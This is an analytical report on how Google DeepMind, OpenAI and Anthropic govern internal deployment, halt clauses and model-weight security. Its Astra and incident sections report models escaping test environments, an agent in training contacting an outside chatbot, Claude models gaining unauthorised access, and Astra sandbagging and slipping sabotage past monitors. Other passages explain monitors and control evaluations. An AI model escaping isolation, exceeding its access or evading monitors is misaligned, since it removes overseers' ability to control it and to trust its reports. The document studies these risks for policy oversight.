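OpenAI already practices much of what version 3 needs for internal use. The company could require the safety review for every frontier model that leaves isolation, whatever its cybersecurity rating, and specify how reliable the monitoring must be. It would also need a rule for large groups of agents that remain in isolation, since their work does not count as deployment under the November stages.

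## Google DeepMind's safety cases for large-scale internal deployment

Google DeepMind's strictest rule for internal use depends on a model's ability to do AI research, whereas OpenAI's rule for large-scale internal deployment depends on a model's hacking ability. If a model greatly speeds up AI research or can automate it, Google must write a safety case before using the model internally for high-risk work, and an internal review body must accept it. Google first extended its reviews to internal use in the September 2025 version of its framework. In the previous version, it had said less about internal use than in the original.

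| Version | What must wait for an accepted safety case | Other provisions on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Nothing specific; a safety case is one of several options | Monitoring and restricted access, as illustrations |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | General release of a model at a misuse or research threshold | Monitoring of a model's reasoning in high-stakes deployments |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | External deployment at those thresholds; large-scale internal deployment at the research thresholds | The same monitoring, as an illustration |
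| 3.1 (April 2026) | External deployment at those thresholds; high-risk internal deployment at the research thresholds | Risk assessment without a safety case at a new, lower threshold |

### The first two versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* described four levels of protection for models in use, numbered 0 to 3. Level 2 combined a safety case with some protection against inappropriate access by insiders, such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. Level 3 was meant to block all access to a dangerous ability, for which Google suggested "highly restricted and monitored internal use". Google called all these options illustrative and had not yet decided which threshold required which level, so none of them were binding.

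Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced the levels with a single process. When a model reached a threshold, staff would develop safeguards and write a safety case, and a corporate governance body would have to find the case adequate before "general availability". Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that every critical capability warranted this process. A footnote limited general availability to public releases without significant restrictions on users or uses, so the rule did not cover internal use or previews for selected customers. Version 2.0 also dropped the suggestion about monitoring large-scale internal deployments.

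Both versions treated research automation as a misuse risk. Google worried that someone might steal or misuse a model that could automate research and use it to build other powerful models. On this view, the obvious protection is to secure the model's weights, and Google's own use of the model seems to pose little risk.

### The September 2025 extension

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI testing group Apollo Research, urged developers to cover internal deployment explicitly in their frameworks. It recommended testing models for scheming and putting controls in place before internal use. Google did part of this five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models at the research thresholds pose a risk of misalignment as well as misuse, because they might act without direction and Google would probably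 build them into its own AI development.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) required the new review when a model had reached one of the research thresholds and its internal deployment was "large scale", a term Google did not define. In the review, Google had to show that its safeguards kept the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

Google listed several kinds of safeguard it might use, including limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits and alignment training. It would test them for both internal and external deployment. The safety case would then cover whether outsiders or the model could get around the safeguards, how the model might improve after the assessment, how widely Google planned to use the model, and whether relevant incidents had already occurred.

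For example, suppose Google wanted a large group of agents to edit its training code. The safety case might describe a test in which staff told an agent to sabotage the code, and report the share of attempts that a monitor caught. It might also show that the agents could not alter the monitor and that a smaller trial had gone well. Google does not prescribe any of this evidence, and it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum probability of harm. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

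When Google assesses misuse safeguards, it may take into account that another company already offers a similar model with weaker protections. It rightly omits this consideration from its list for research automation. OpenAI's similar exception, by contrast, could in principle apply to internal safeguards too.

### How firm the commitment is

Google states a commitment rather than an intention, writing that large-scale internal deployments "take place only after" the reviewing body finds the safety case adequate. Version 3.0 also dropped a warning that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

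An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework introduced its summary of the conditions for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which left room to approve a model on other grounds. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) omits "for example". Google can still change the framework at any time, as other developers can change theirs.

Google DeepMind is less clear about who decides. Version 2.0 of its framework gave three examples of bodies that could approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Since version 3.0, the framework has referred only to "the appropriate governance function". The governance section that Google added in version 3.1 is three sentences long and names no body. Google does not say whether the reviewers must be independent of the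 team that wants to use the model. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

A more basic problem is the definition of the lower research threshold. In version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. Google shortened this to "has been used" in version 3.0 and kept the change in version 3.1. Google would probably have to use a model heavily in its own research before overall progress sped up, but the review is supposed to come before such use. The review would therefore come too late for the first model that causes such an acceleration.

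Google's "alert thresholds" partly address this problem by warning that a model is getting close to a critical level. After an alert, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response, and it may add safeguards early, but it does not have to write a safety case at that point. The higher research threshold avoids the problem because it depends on whether a model *can* automate a research team's work, which Google can test in advance.

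### Models that might work against oversight

Google's framework has separate provisions for a model that deliberately undermines human control, which Google called "deceptive alignment" in version 2.0. That version focused on instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal, including how to get around the people overseeing it. The two most important components are situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight.

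At Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning in high-stakes deployments and looks for signs of such behaviour. At Level 2, Google cannot rule this out even with monitoring. It offered no safeguard for that level and described the problem as one for further research.

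Google DeepMind also linked these levels to safety cases. A developer could argue that a model was below Level 1 and so incapable of substantially undermining control. If that argument no longer held, the developer could argue that its monitor would catch the model, but would have to support this with a "control evaluation", a red-teaming exercise that tests the safeguards. A model reached Level 2 when neither argument held. The standard was demanding because the safety case had to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". However, Google presented it as something that AI developers "should" do, not as a promise of its own.

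In version 3.0, Google extended safety cases to internal use for research automation but weakened its provisions for deceptive models. The section on those models now mentioned internal use explicitly, stating that monitoring "may be applied in high-stakes internal deployments", but Google called monitoring "one possible mitigation", where it had earlier called it an effective one. Google also labelled the whole section "illustrative only", set no conditions for accepting the risk, and removed the passage on control evaluations. In its later report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

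### What changed in April 2026

Google DeepMind introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" in version 3.1. These are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, has almost the same definition as the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 but, unlike that level, it comes with obligations.

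When a model reaches this level, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments", which estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and must cover high-risk internal deployments. If Google finds the internal risk unacceptable without further safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, it must add them. The governance function must also accept the remaining risk before a high-risk internal deployment begins. Google still requires a full safety case only at the research thresholds.

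This is probably the most useful change for internal use, because a model could become good at evading oversight long before it dramatically sped up research. The change also has two weaknesses.

Google may accept the risk if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Under version 2.0, the safety case had to hold even for a hostile model. Evidence about a model's propensities comes largely from watching how it behaves. The new exception is therefore least reliable for the models it applies to, because their high situational awareness makes them the most likely to recognise a test and behave well.

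The other weakness is that Google no longer has Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, the threshold for the point at which reading a model's reasoning stops being enough. Google may consider the strength of its defences in its periodic assessments, so a careful assessor should notice that point, but reaching it no longer triggers anything by itself.

Google also defined "high-risk" internal deployment, the term that replaced "large scale". It covers uses that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. This is a clear improvement, because Google had not defined "large scale".

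The definition still leaves out "further development". An agent that has tools during training can cause problems before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. Because Google's full assessment can come after internal use begins, staff may start high-risk work with a model before Google knows the model has reached a threshold.

Version 3.1 explains that internal use is exempt from the misuse safeguards because Google DeepMind believes that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with misuse by its own staff. The company says it will keep monitoring the risk. These controls make it less likely that a dangerous person gets access to a model, but they do less to stop a trusted employee whose intentions change, or an attacker who takes over that employee's account.

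### What Google has reported about its models

Google's recent findings suggest that no Gemini model has yet triggered the requirement for an internal safety case. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which is evidence that the lower research threshold has not been reached. It also found that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved", which is evidence that the higher threshold has not been reached either.

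The qualification "end-to-end" matters because models can take over much of a company's research, and gain opportunities for sabotage, without speeding up overall progress much. The lower stealth threshold is useful in such cases.

Google may rely on information about its own research progress when it assesses the research thresholds. It reasons that outsiders could put more effort than Google into getting a model to help with an attack, but are unlikely to put significantly more into AI research. Internal data is therefore a sensible source, but relying on it makes Google's conclusion hard for anyone else to check. The Argon report has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but none within its assessments of research automation and loss of control.

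The report includes an assessment of loss-of-control risk, about eleven pages long, that sets out its key assumptions. Google must assess this kind of risk periodically for any model at the stealth threshold. Another section covers "AI control", a category in which Google includes monitoring and prevention.

Argon is no longer Google's strongest model. On 28 October, the company announced a stronger one, Gemini 4 Carbon, and emphasised its cybersecurity and long-horizon abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A model that can work for longer without help is more useful for automating research, so the findings about Argon may not hold for Carbon.

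### An argument, a safeguard or a report

Google requires a reviewed argument, OpenAI requires a safeguard and Anthropic requires a published report. Google's approach is the most flexible, since a safety case can address whatever makes a particular model and use dangerous, but its quality depends on reviewers whom Google does not name. Google has not promised to publish the case, and it aims to inform governments only if a model at a critical threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It is easier to check whether OpenAI has a safeguard in place, but a running monitor can still miss most sabotage. Anthropic's reports give outsiders an argument to criticise, but they can appear after internal use has begun. Anthropic (2025) wrote its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis could also cover later models with similar abilities and risks. Like Google, Anthropic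 has also made wider internal use wait for a review. It introduced a 24-hour alignment review before broader internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

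## Clauses that halt development, and their first test

A halt clause is a company's promise about what it will do if it can't meet its own conditions for continuing development. The safeguards and reviews described so far assume that the company will meet them. An older edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set conditions for halting development in their early frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others later published halt clauses. OpenAI's clause had its first real test in August 2026.

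A halt on development can restrict internal use without mentioning it, because employees cannot use a model that the company never finishes training. It also directly stops some use that occurs during training, such as in reinforcement learning, where a model may be running code and operating tools in thousands of practice sessions at once.

This reasoning fails once a usable checkpoint exists. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every week and discovers in week ten that the model has crossed a threshold. The company stops the run, but it still has the week-ten checkpoint, with all the abilities that led it to stop. Unless another rule applies, engineers could give that checkpoint tools and start using it the same afternoon. They could also make it more capable without further training by building better software around it.

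The effect of a halt also depends on which models it covers. A clause that froze development of only the dangerous model would still let engineers use that model to write training code for its successor, because that work counts as developing the successor. This is one of the riskiest uses of the model. A clause that froze development of every model of similar ability would prevent it, but would still let the company use the existing checkpoint on its security systems. Halting training is therefore more effective at preventing a more dangerous model from being built than at controlling the one the company already has.

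### What Anthropic promised to stop

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the model's AI Safety Level. The promise was broad because failing to meet any of the procedures could trigger it. Anthropic's deployment measures also covered internal use, so a delay could have kept a model from staff as well as customers. Anthropic made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

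Version 2.0 had a more detailed procedure. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers or move its weights to an isolated network. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from deployment and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security.

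Deleting the weights would have ended internal use, but Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to delete them.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the explicit promise to pause training. If a model required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would not train an equally or more capable one until it had met that standard. It would compare the new model's abilities with the old one's during training and pause if necessary. Because this tied the pause to protection against theft, a company with excellent security could have continued training even if it had no way to catch its own agents sabotaging code.

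Anthropic had also already said in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. No training run is publicly known to have stopped under either version.

### Promises that depend on competitors

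In February 2026, Anthropic "dialed back that language" (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In Appendix A of version 3, it makes narrower promises to keep up with competitors' safety efforts and to delay development if it believes both that it has a significant lead over them and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but it does not have to.

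Anthropic treats safety as a collective-action problem, in which a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. If Anthropic is well ahead, the problem disappears, because it can slow down to work on safety and still be in front. Under a promise limited to that case, Anthropic would have to pause only when a pause would help.

Apart from Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about broken promises, the new condition has a practical weakness. When two or three companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so the promise to delay doesn't apply to any of them. Yet a close race is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Even if every developer copied Appendix A, those in a close race could all continue development.

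Anthropic could answer that this describes the world accurately and that only an agreement or a law can change it. That is reasonable if pausing is as damaging and ineffective as Anthropic fears. In 2023, nobody could check whether it was, because no leading company had tried pausing.

### OpenAI's clause at the Critical level

OpenAI made no such exception for a close race. Under version 2 of its framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

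The word "specified" weakens this clause, which on its own would let OpenAI resume development once it had written down an adequate standard, before building any safeguards to meet it. But a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Under the two rules together, OpenAI must stop until it knows what protections it needs, and can then continue only with adequate protections in place.

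OpenAI had written a detailed but illustrative account of the safeguards it expected at High, but none for Critical. Its first Critical model would therefore trigger a halt unless OpenAI wrote one in time.

The safeguards rule also applies earlier than the halt, since it covers models that OpenAI only expects to reach Critical. Neither provision clearly requires staff to stop using an existing checkpoint. The relevant section's heading includes "internal use", but its text requires safeguards "during development".

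| Framework | What triggers the halt | What stops | When it can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Scaling outruns the safety procedures for the model's level | Scaling, deployment or both | When Anthropic can follow the procedures |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | A model needs a security standard that Anthropic has not reached | Training of equally or more capable models | When the security standard is in place |
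| Anthropic 3, Appendix A | Anthropic believes it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Development, which Anthropic delays | When the risk is under control or the lead is gone |
| OpenAI beta | A model still scores critical with its safeguards | Further development | When safeguards bring the score down to high |
| OpenAI 2 | A model reaches Critical | Further development | When OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

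OpenAI's beta was stricter about resuming, because the safeguards had to have actually reduced the model's score.

### Astra from July to September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, OpenAI immediately paused some work in its research clusters. The pause covered any run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the incident.

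OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. A threshold cannot prevent that kind of mistake, because it takes effect only after someone recognises how capable the model is.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent.

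OpenAI paused "activities", which went further than its halt clause clearly required. An employee who wanted Astra to search a codebase for bugs was not necessarily developing Astra, but would still have had to wait if the environment fell short of the new controls. Anyone whose work already met the controls could continue. OpenAI's monitoring requirement covered all use of Astra with tools, but not employees who only exchanged messages with it.

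On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Its largest planned run was still on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and gathered more evidence of alignment. Some Astra training and tests met the strictest security requirements, but a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

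The company also described how monitoring could stop a run. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

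Chief executive Sam Altman called it "a good time to slow down". Safety lead Mia Glaese said OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

Ten days later, on 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was training future versions of Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released the model to the public on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability.

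The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

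### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that this was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI never claimed to have stopped all of Astra's development.

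The two-week pause is also weaker evidence for the clause than it looks, because OpenAI would probably have paused that training without any rule about Critical models. In its September account, OpenAI places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and explains it as a chance to harden its training systems, although it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI has not published exact dates, so the pause may have begun before anyone thought Astra might be Critical.

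The restrictions announced on 7 August are better evidence because OpenAI explicitly linked them to Astra's results. The continued hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to one cause, since OpenAI cited the incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its internal research.

Whether all this met the clause depends on when the duty to halt began and what was enough to end it.

| Reading of the clause | Duty begins | Duty ends | Did OpenAI comply? |
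|---|---|---|---|
| Only a formal designation triggers the halt | 1 September | The same day, if the published safeguards count as a specified standard | Yes, without halting anything |
| Being unable to rule out Critical triggers it, and a written standard ends it | 7 August | When OpenAI had specified an adequate standard, on a date it has not published | Unclear |
| Being unable to rule out Critical triggers it, and only working safeguards end it | 7 August | When adequate safeguards were in operation | Only if the early controls were already adequate for the work that continued |

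The reading that requires a formal designation fits the clause's text best, since the instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold. But this reading makes the clause nearly useless, because a company could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" stage until its safeguards were ready, then designate it and continue without pausing. The large run restarted four days before the designation and the release came two days after it, so the designation did not visibly stop anything.

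If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI's best defence is that it had specified the necessary controls by then and stopped whatever failed to meet them. It listed several controls that day. But on 18 August it said it had defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks and had only started to implement them. Its fullest public account of the safeguards for Critical cyber capability appeared on 1 September, after the restart. OpenAI may have had a complete internal standard earlier, but no published document shows this, and OpenAI had not published the revised framework, where such a standard would naturally appear.

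OpenAI probably satisfied the narrowest reading of its clause, but it has not shown that it satisfied a stricter one. Its selective approach may still have been safer than halting all development, because it let alignment research continue in the most secure environments. A full halt would have delayed the tests that showed how Astra behaved, and staff could still have used the checkpoint.

### Were the safeguards adequate?

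OpenAI also had to make the safeguards themselves good enough. It found that Astra could cause severe cyber harm if an attacker misused it or if the model took unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI noted that the risk of unauthorised actions applied to internal development as well as release.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. It refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals matter less inside the company, where the greater concern is an agent that already has access to valuable systems.

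For that problem, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This is an improvement, but some worrying behaviour remained in ordinary work.

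The same overview contains findings that weaken the case for relying on monitors. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI emphasised that these results came mainly from tests in which it had given Astra such instructions. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text.

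OpenAI was therefore relying more heavily on Astra being well behaved, while one of its ways of checking this had become less reliable. The company concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release. Version 2 has no numerical standard that an outsider could use to test that conclusion.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI said securing its research environments had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it released Astra less than a month after the first warning. A company in a close race could evidently hold back its largest training run for weeks and still release a leading model.

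This weakens Anthropic's argument against unilateral pauses, at least for short, targeted ones. It has much less bearing on a pause of a year, or one with no foreseeable end. OpenAI could also expect to resume once it had completed a list of engineering tasks. It would have had no such list if the missing safeguard had been a reliable way to read a model's goals.

When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed shortly before, in July, that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. Those tests may not have had the same protections as Anthropic's training runs, but the Hugging Face incident had also begun in a test.

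Axios was sceptical of both companies, noting that they were delaying some releases and, in OpenAI's case, pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". It also reported that the frontier companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. The letter is at least an attempt at the collective action that Anthropic considers necessary. A shared commitment to slow down could remove much of the competitive disadvantage of doing so, provided that each company could check what the others were doing internally.

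Others doubted OpenAI's priorities more generally. Constantin pointed out that the company had dissolved its preparedness team in July, a month before announcing that it would rewrite the framework. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next more than any missing rule. OpenAI responded that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

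### Safety cases before training continues

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on the 20th. As in July, OpenAI paused because of an actual failure and did not have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which a reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model should start or continue only after the company has documented why this is safe. A halt clause, by contrast, lets training continue until something triggers a stop. The guidelines would therefore cover a model that nobody suspects of being Critical, such as the one in the Hugging Face incident.

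*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the proposed procedure. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Another team member then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

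A run could also stop after approval. Monitors would need to catch a large share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause would address delays caused by unanswered alerts, but not the delay in the September incident, when the job kept running for hours after a person had begun investigating. OpenAI would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered security flaw undermined the safety case.

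Under the guidelines, OpenAI would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions in training, testing and internal deployment. The leader responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case, and this would count in performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

The guidelines do not yet bind OpenAI as its framework does. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its framework for codifying the practices was still unfinished. OpenAI was reportedly already putting the recommendations into effect internally. An executive may therefore already be able to veto a run, but OpenAI could change the procedure without breaking a published commitment.

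The veto also belongs to executives of the company that wants to train the model. The dissenting report could be a useful check on them if employees feel free to write it honestly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni question whether they do. OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff, and Wang had helped lead its safety-case programme. In an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledged that different accounts of the events were circulating. But their request for clear internal procedures is relevant whatever the reasons for the dismissals, because an employee who has to argue against a colleague's training run needs to know what information they may use and whom they may consult.

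Even under a binding version, if the chief scientist vetoed the next stage of training, the checkpoint from the previous stage would remain available, and a safety case for training would not settle whether staff could use it. OpenAI now has a separate safety review before a model leaves isolation for internal use. For a training veto to restrict internal use as well, the company would have to reopen that review whenever the reason for the veto also applied to the checkpoint staff were using.

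## Security for model weights, required whether or not a model is released

Someone could steal a checkpoint even if nobody is allowed to use it. A thief who copies the weights avoids the developer's filters, account checks and usage monitoring, because these run on the developer's own servers, and can also train away the model's refusals. This danger begins as soon as a company saves a capable checkpoint, so security is the safeguard that most often applies before release.

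Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reports that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

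Some features of weights make them easier to guard. They can fill terabytes, so a company can slow a thief down by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to copy. Most users also never need to read the whole file, so a company can give them an interface that returns the model's answers without letting them copy its weights.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

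RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It estimated which kinds of attacker could use each method, then defined five security levels, each of which should stop a more capable class of attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Use in the three main frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
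| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Google, for dangerous misuse; raised to "SL2+" in April 2026 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Google, for models that have substantially accelerated AI research |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Google, for models that can automate a research team; Anthropic, as a rough recommendation for its two highest capability thresholds |
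| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | None |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the attackers at the top of the scale as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, stopping these attackers takes physical, insider and supply-chain security as well as good software.

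Companies don't publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This was one person's guess, but it suggests SL4 would be a large step for most of them.

### What each company requires

Under Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies, its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target. Anthropic left out states that specifically target the company and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It required access controls, monitoring and independent testing, and expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

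The policy set conditions for when Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model, so a model that met the threshold needed the same protection against theft whether Anthropic sold it or kept it for its staff.

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for meeting the standard. No employee would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, get approval and confirm the request on a hardware device. They would then get temporary access with the fewest permissions possible. Researchers would use tools that didn't expose the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to store fake weights so that it could detect intruders who accessed them.

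Anthropic first activated the standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI also requires security controls earlier than most of its other safeguards, applying them to models at the High level "as they are developed". Appendix C.3 of its framework lists the controls, which are the same for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. They include strict limits on access, several layers of defence, staff on call around the clock and outside audits. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure.

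The listed measures are sensible, but OpenAI does not say how capable an attacker they should stop, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The framework also has no stricter standard for Critical models such as Astra.

Google is the most explicit about security levels, recommending one for each critical capability. In September 2025, it recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, and in April 2026 it raised all three to SL2+. The new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a search of the training data for signs of tampering. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts this among the update's main improvements.

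Google recommends more security for models that automate research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to build far more capable models. It recommends only SL3 for models that have accelerated research without fully automating it, because it expects much of that acceleration to come from how a company builds models into its work, which a thief would not get by copying the weights. It recommends SL4 for models that fully automate research, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt that level.

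Part of Google's reasoning about weapons is weak because the people who steal a model don't have to be the ones who use it. Google argues that the groups who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it, but a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online.

Google can also accept a lower security level than it recommends. It may judge a model's security adequate if, for example, that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer had only SL2 security, Google could use this clause to accept SL2 for a model that can automate AI research.

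| Framework | When security applies | Attackers it should stop | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | When Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even if it only stores the model | Non-state groups and untargeted state programmes | Covers only employees without access to systems that process weights |
| OpenAI 2 | While a High model is in development | "External and internal adversaries", with no level of skill given | Covers them without a stated exception |
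| Google 3.1 | Before further development or deployment of a model at a critical capability | Set by the RAND level for that capability | Extra measures from SL2+ upwards |

### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Anthropic narrowed its security standard for model weights eight days before activating it. Among insiders, the earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard was meant to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider.

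"Sophisticated" is a misleading word here, because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone, whatever their hacking skill, who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A talented hacker in the sales department without that access would count as a basic insider. Anthropic still promised strong controls against basic insiders, but the standard left out sophisticated insiders, who would find it easiest to steal the weights.

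Anthropic said that relatively few employees might be capable of theft. It did not say how many could request access, or define a system that "processes" weights. Any server that runs the model processes weights in some sense, and if the term is read that broadly, the exclusion could cover much of the engineering staff.

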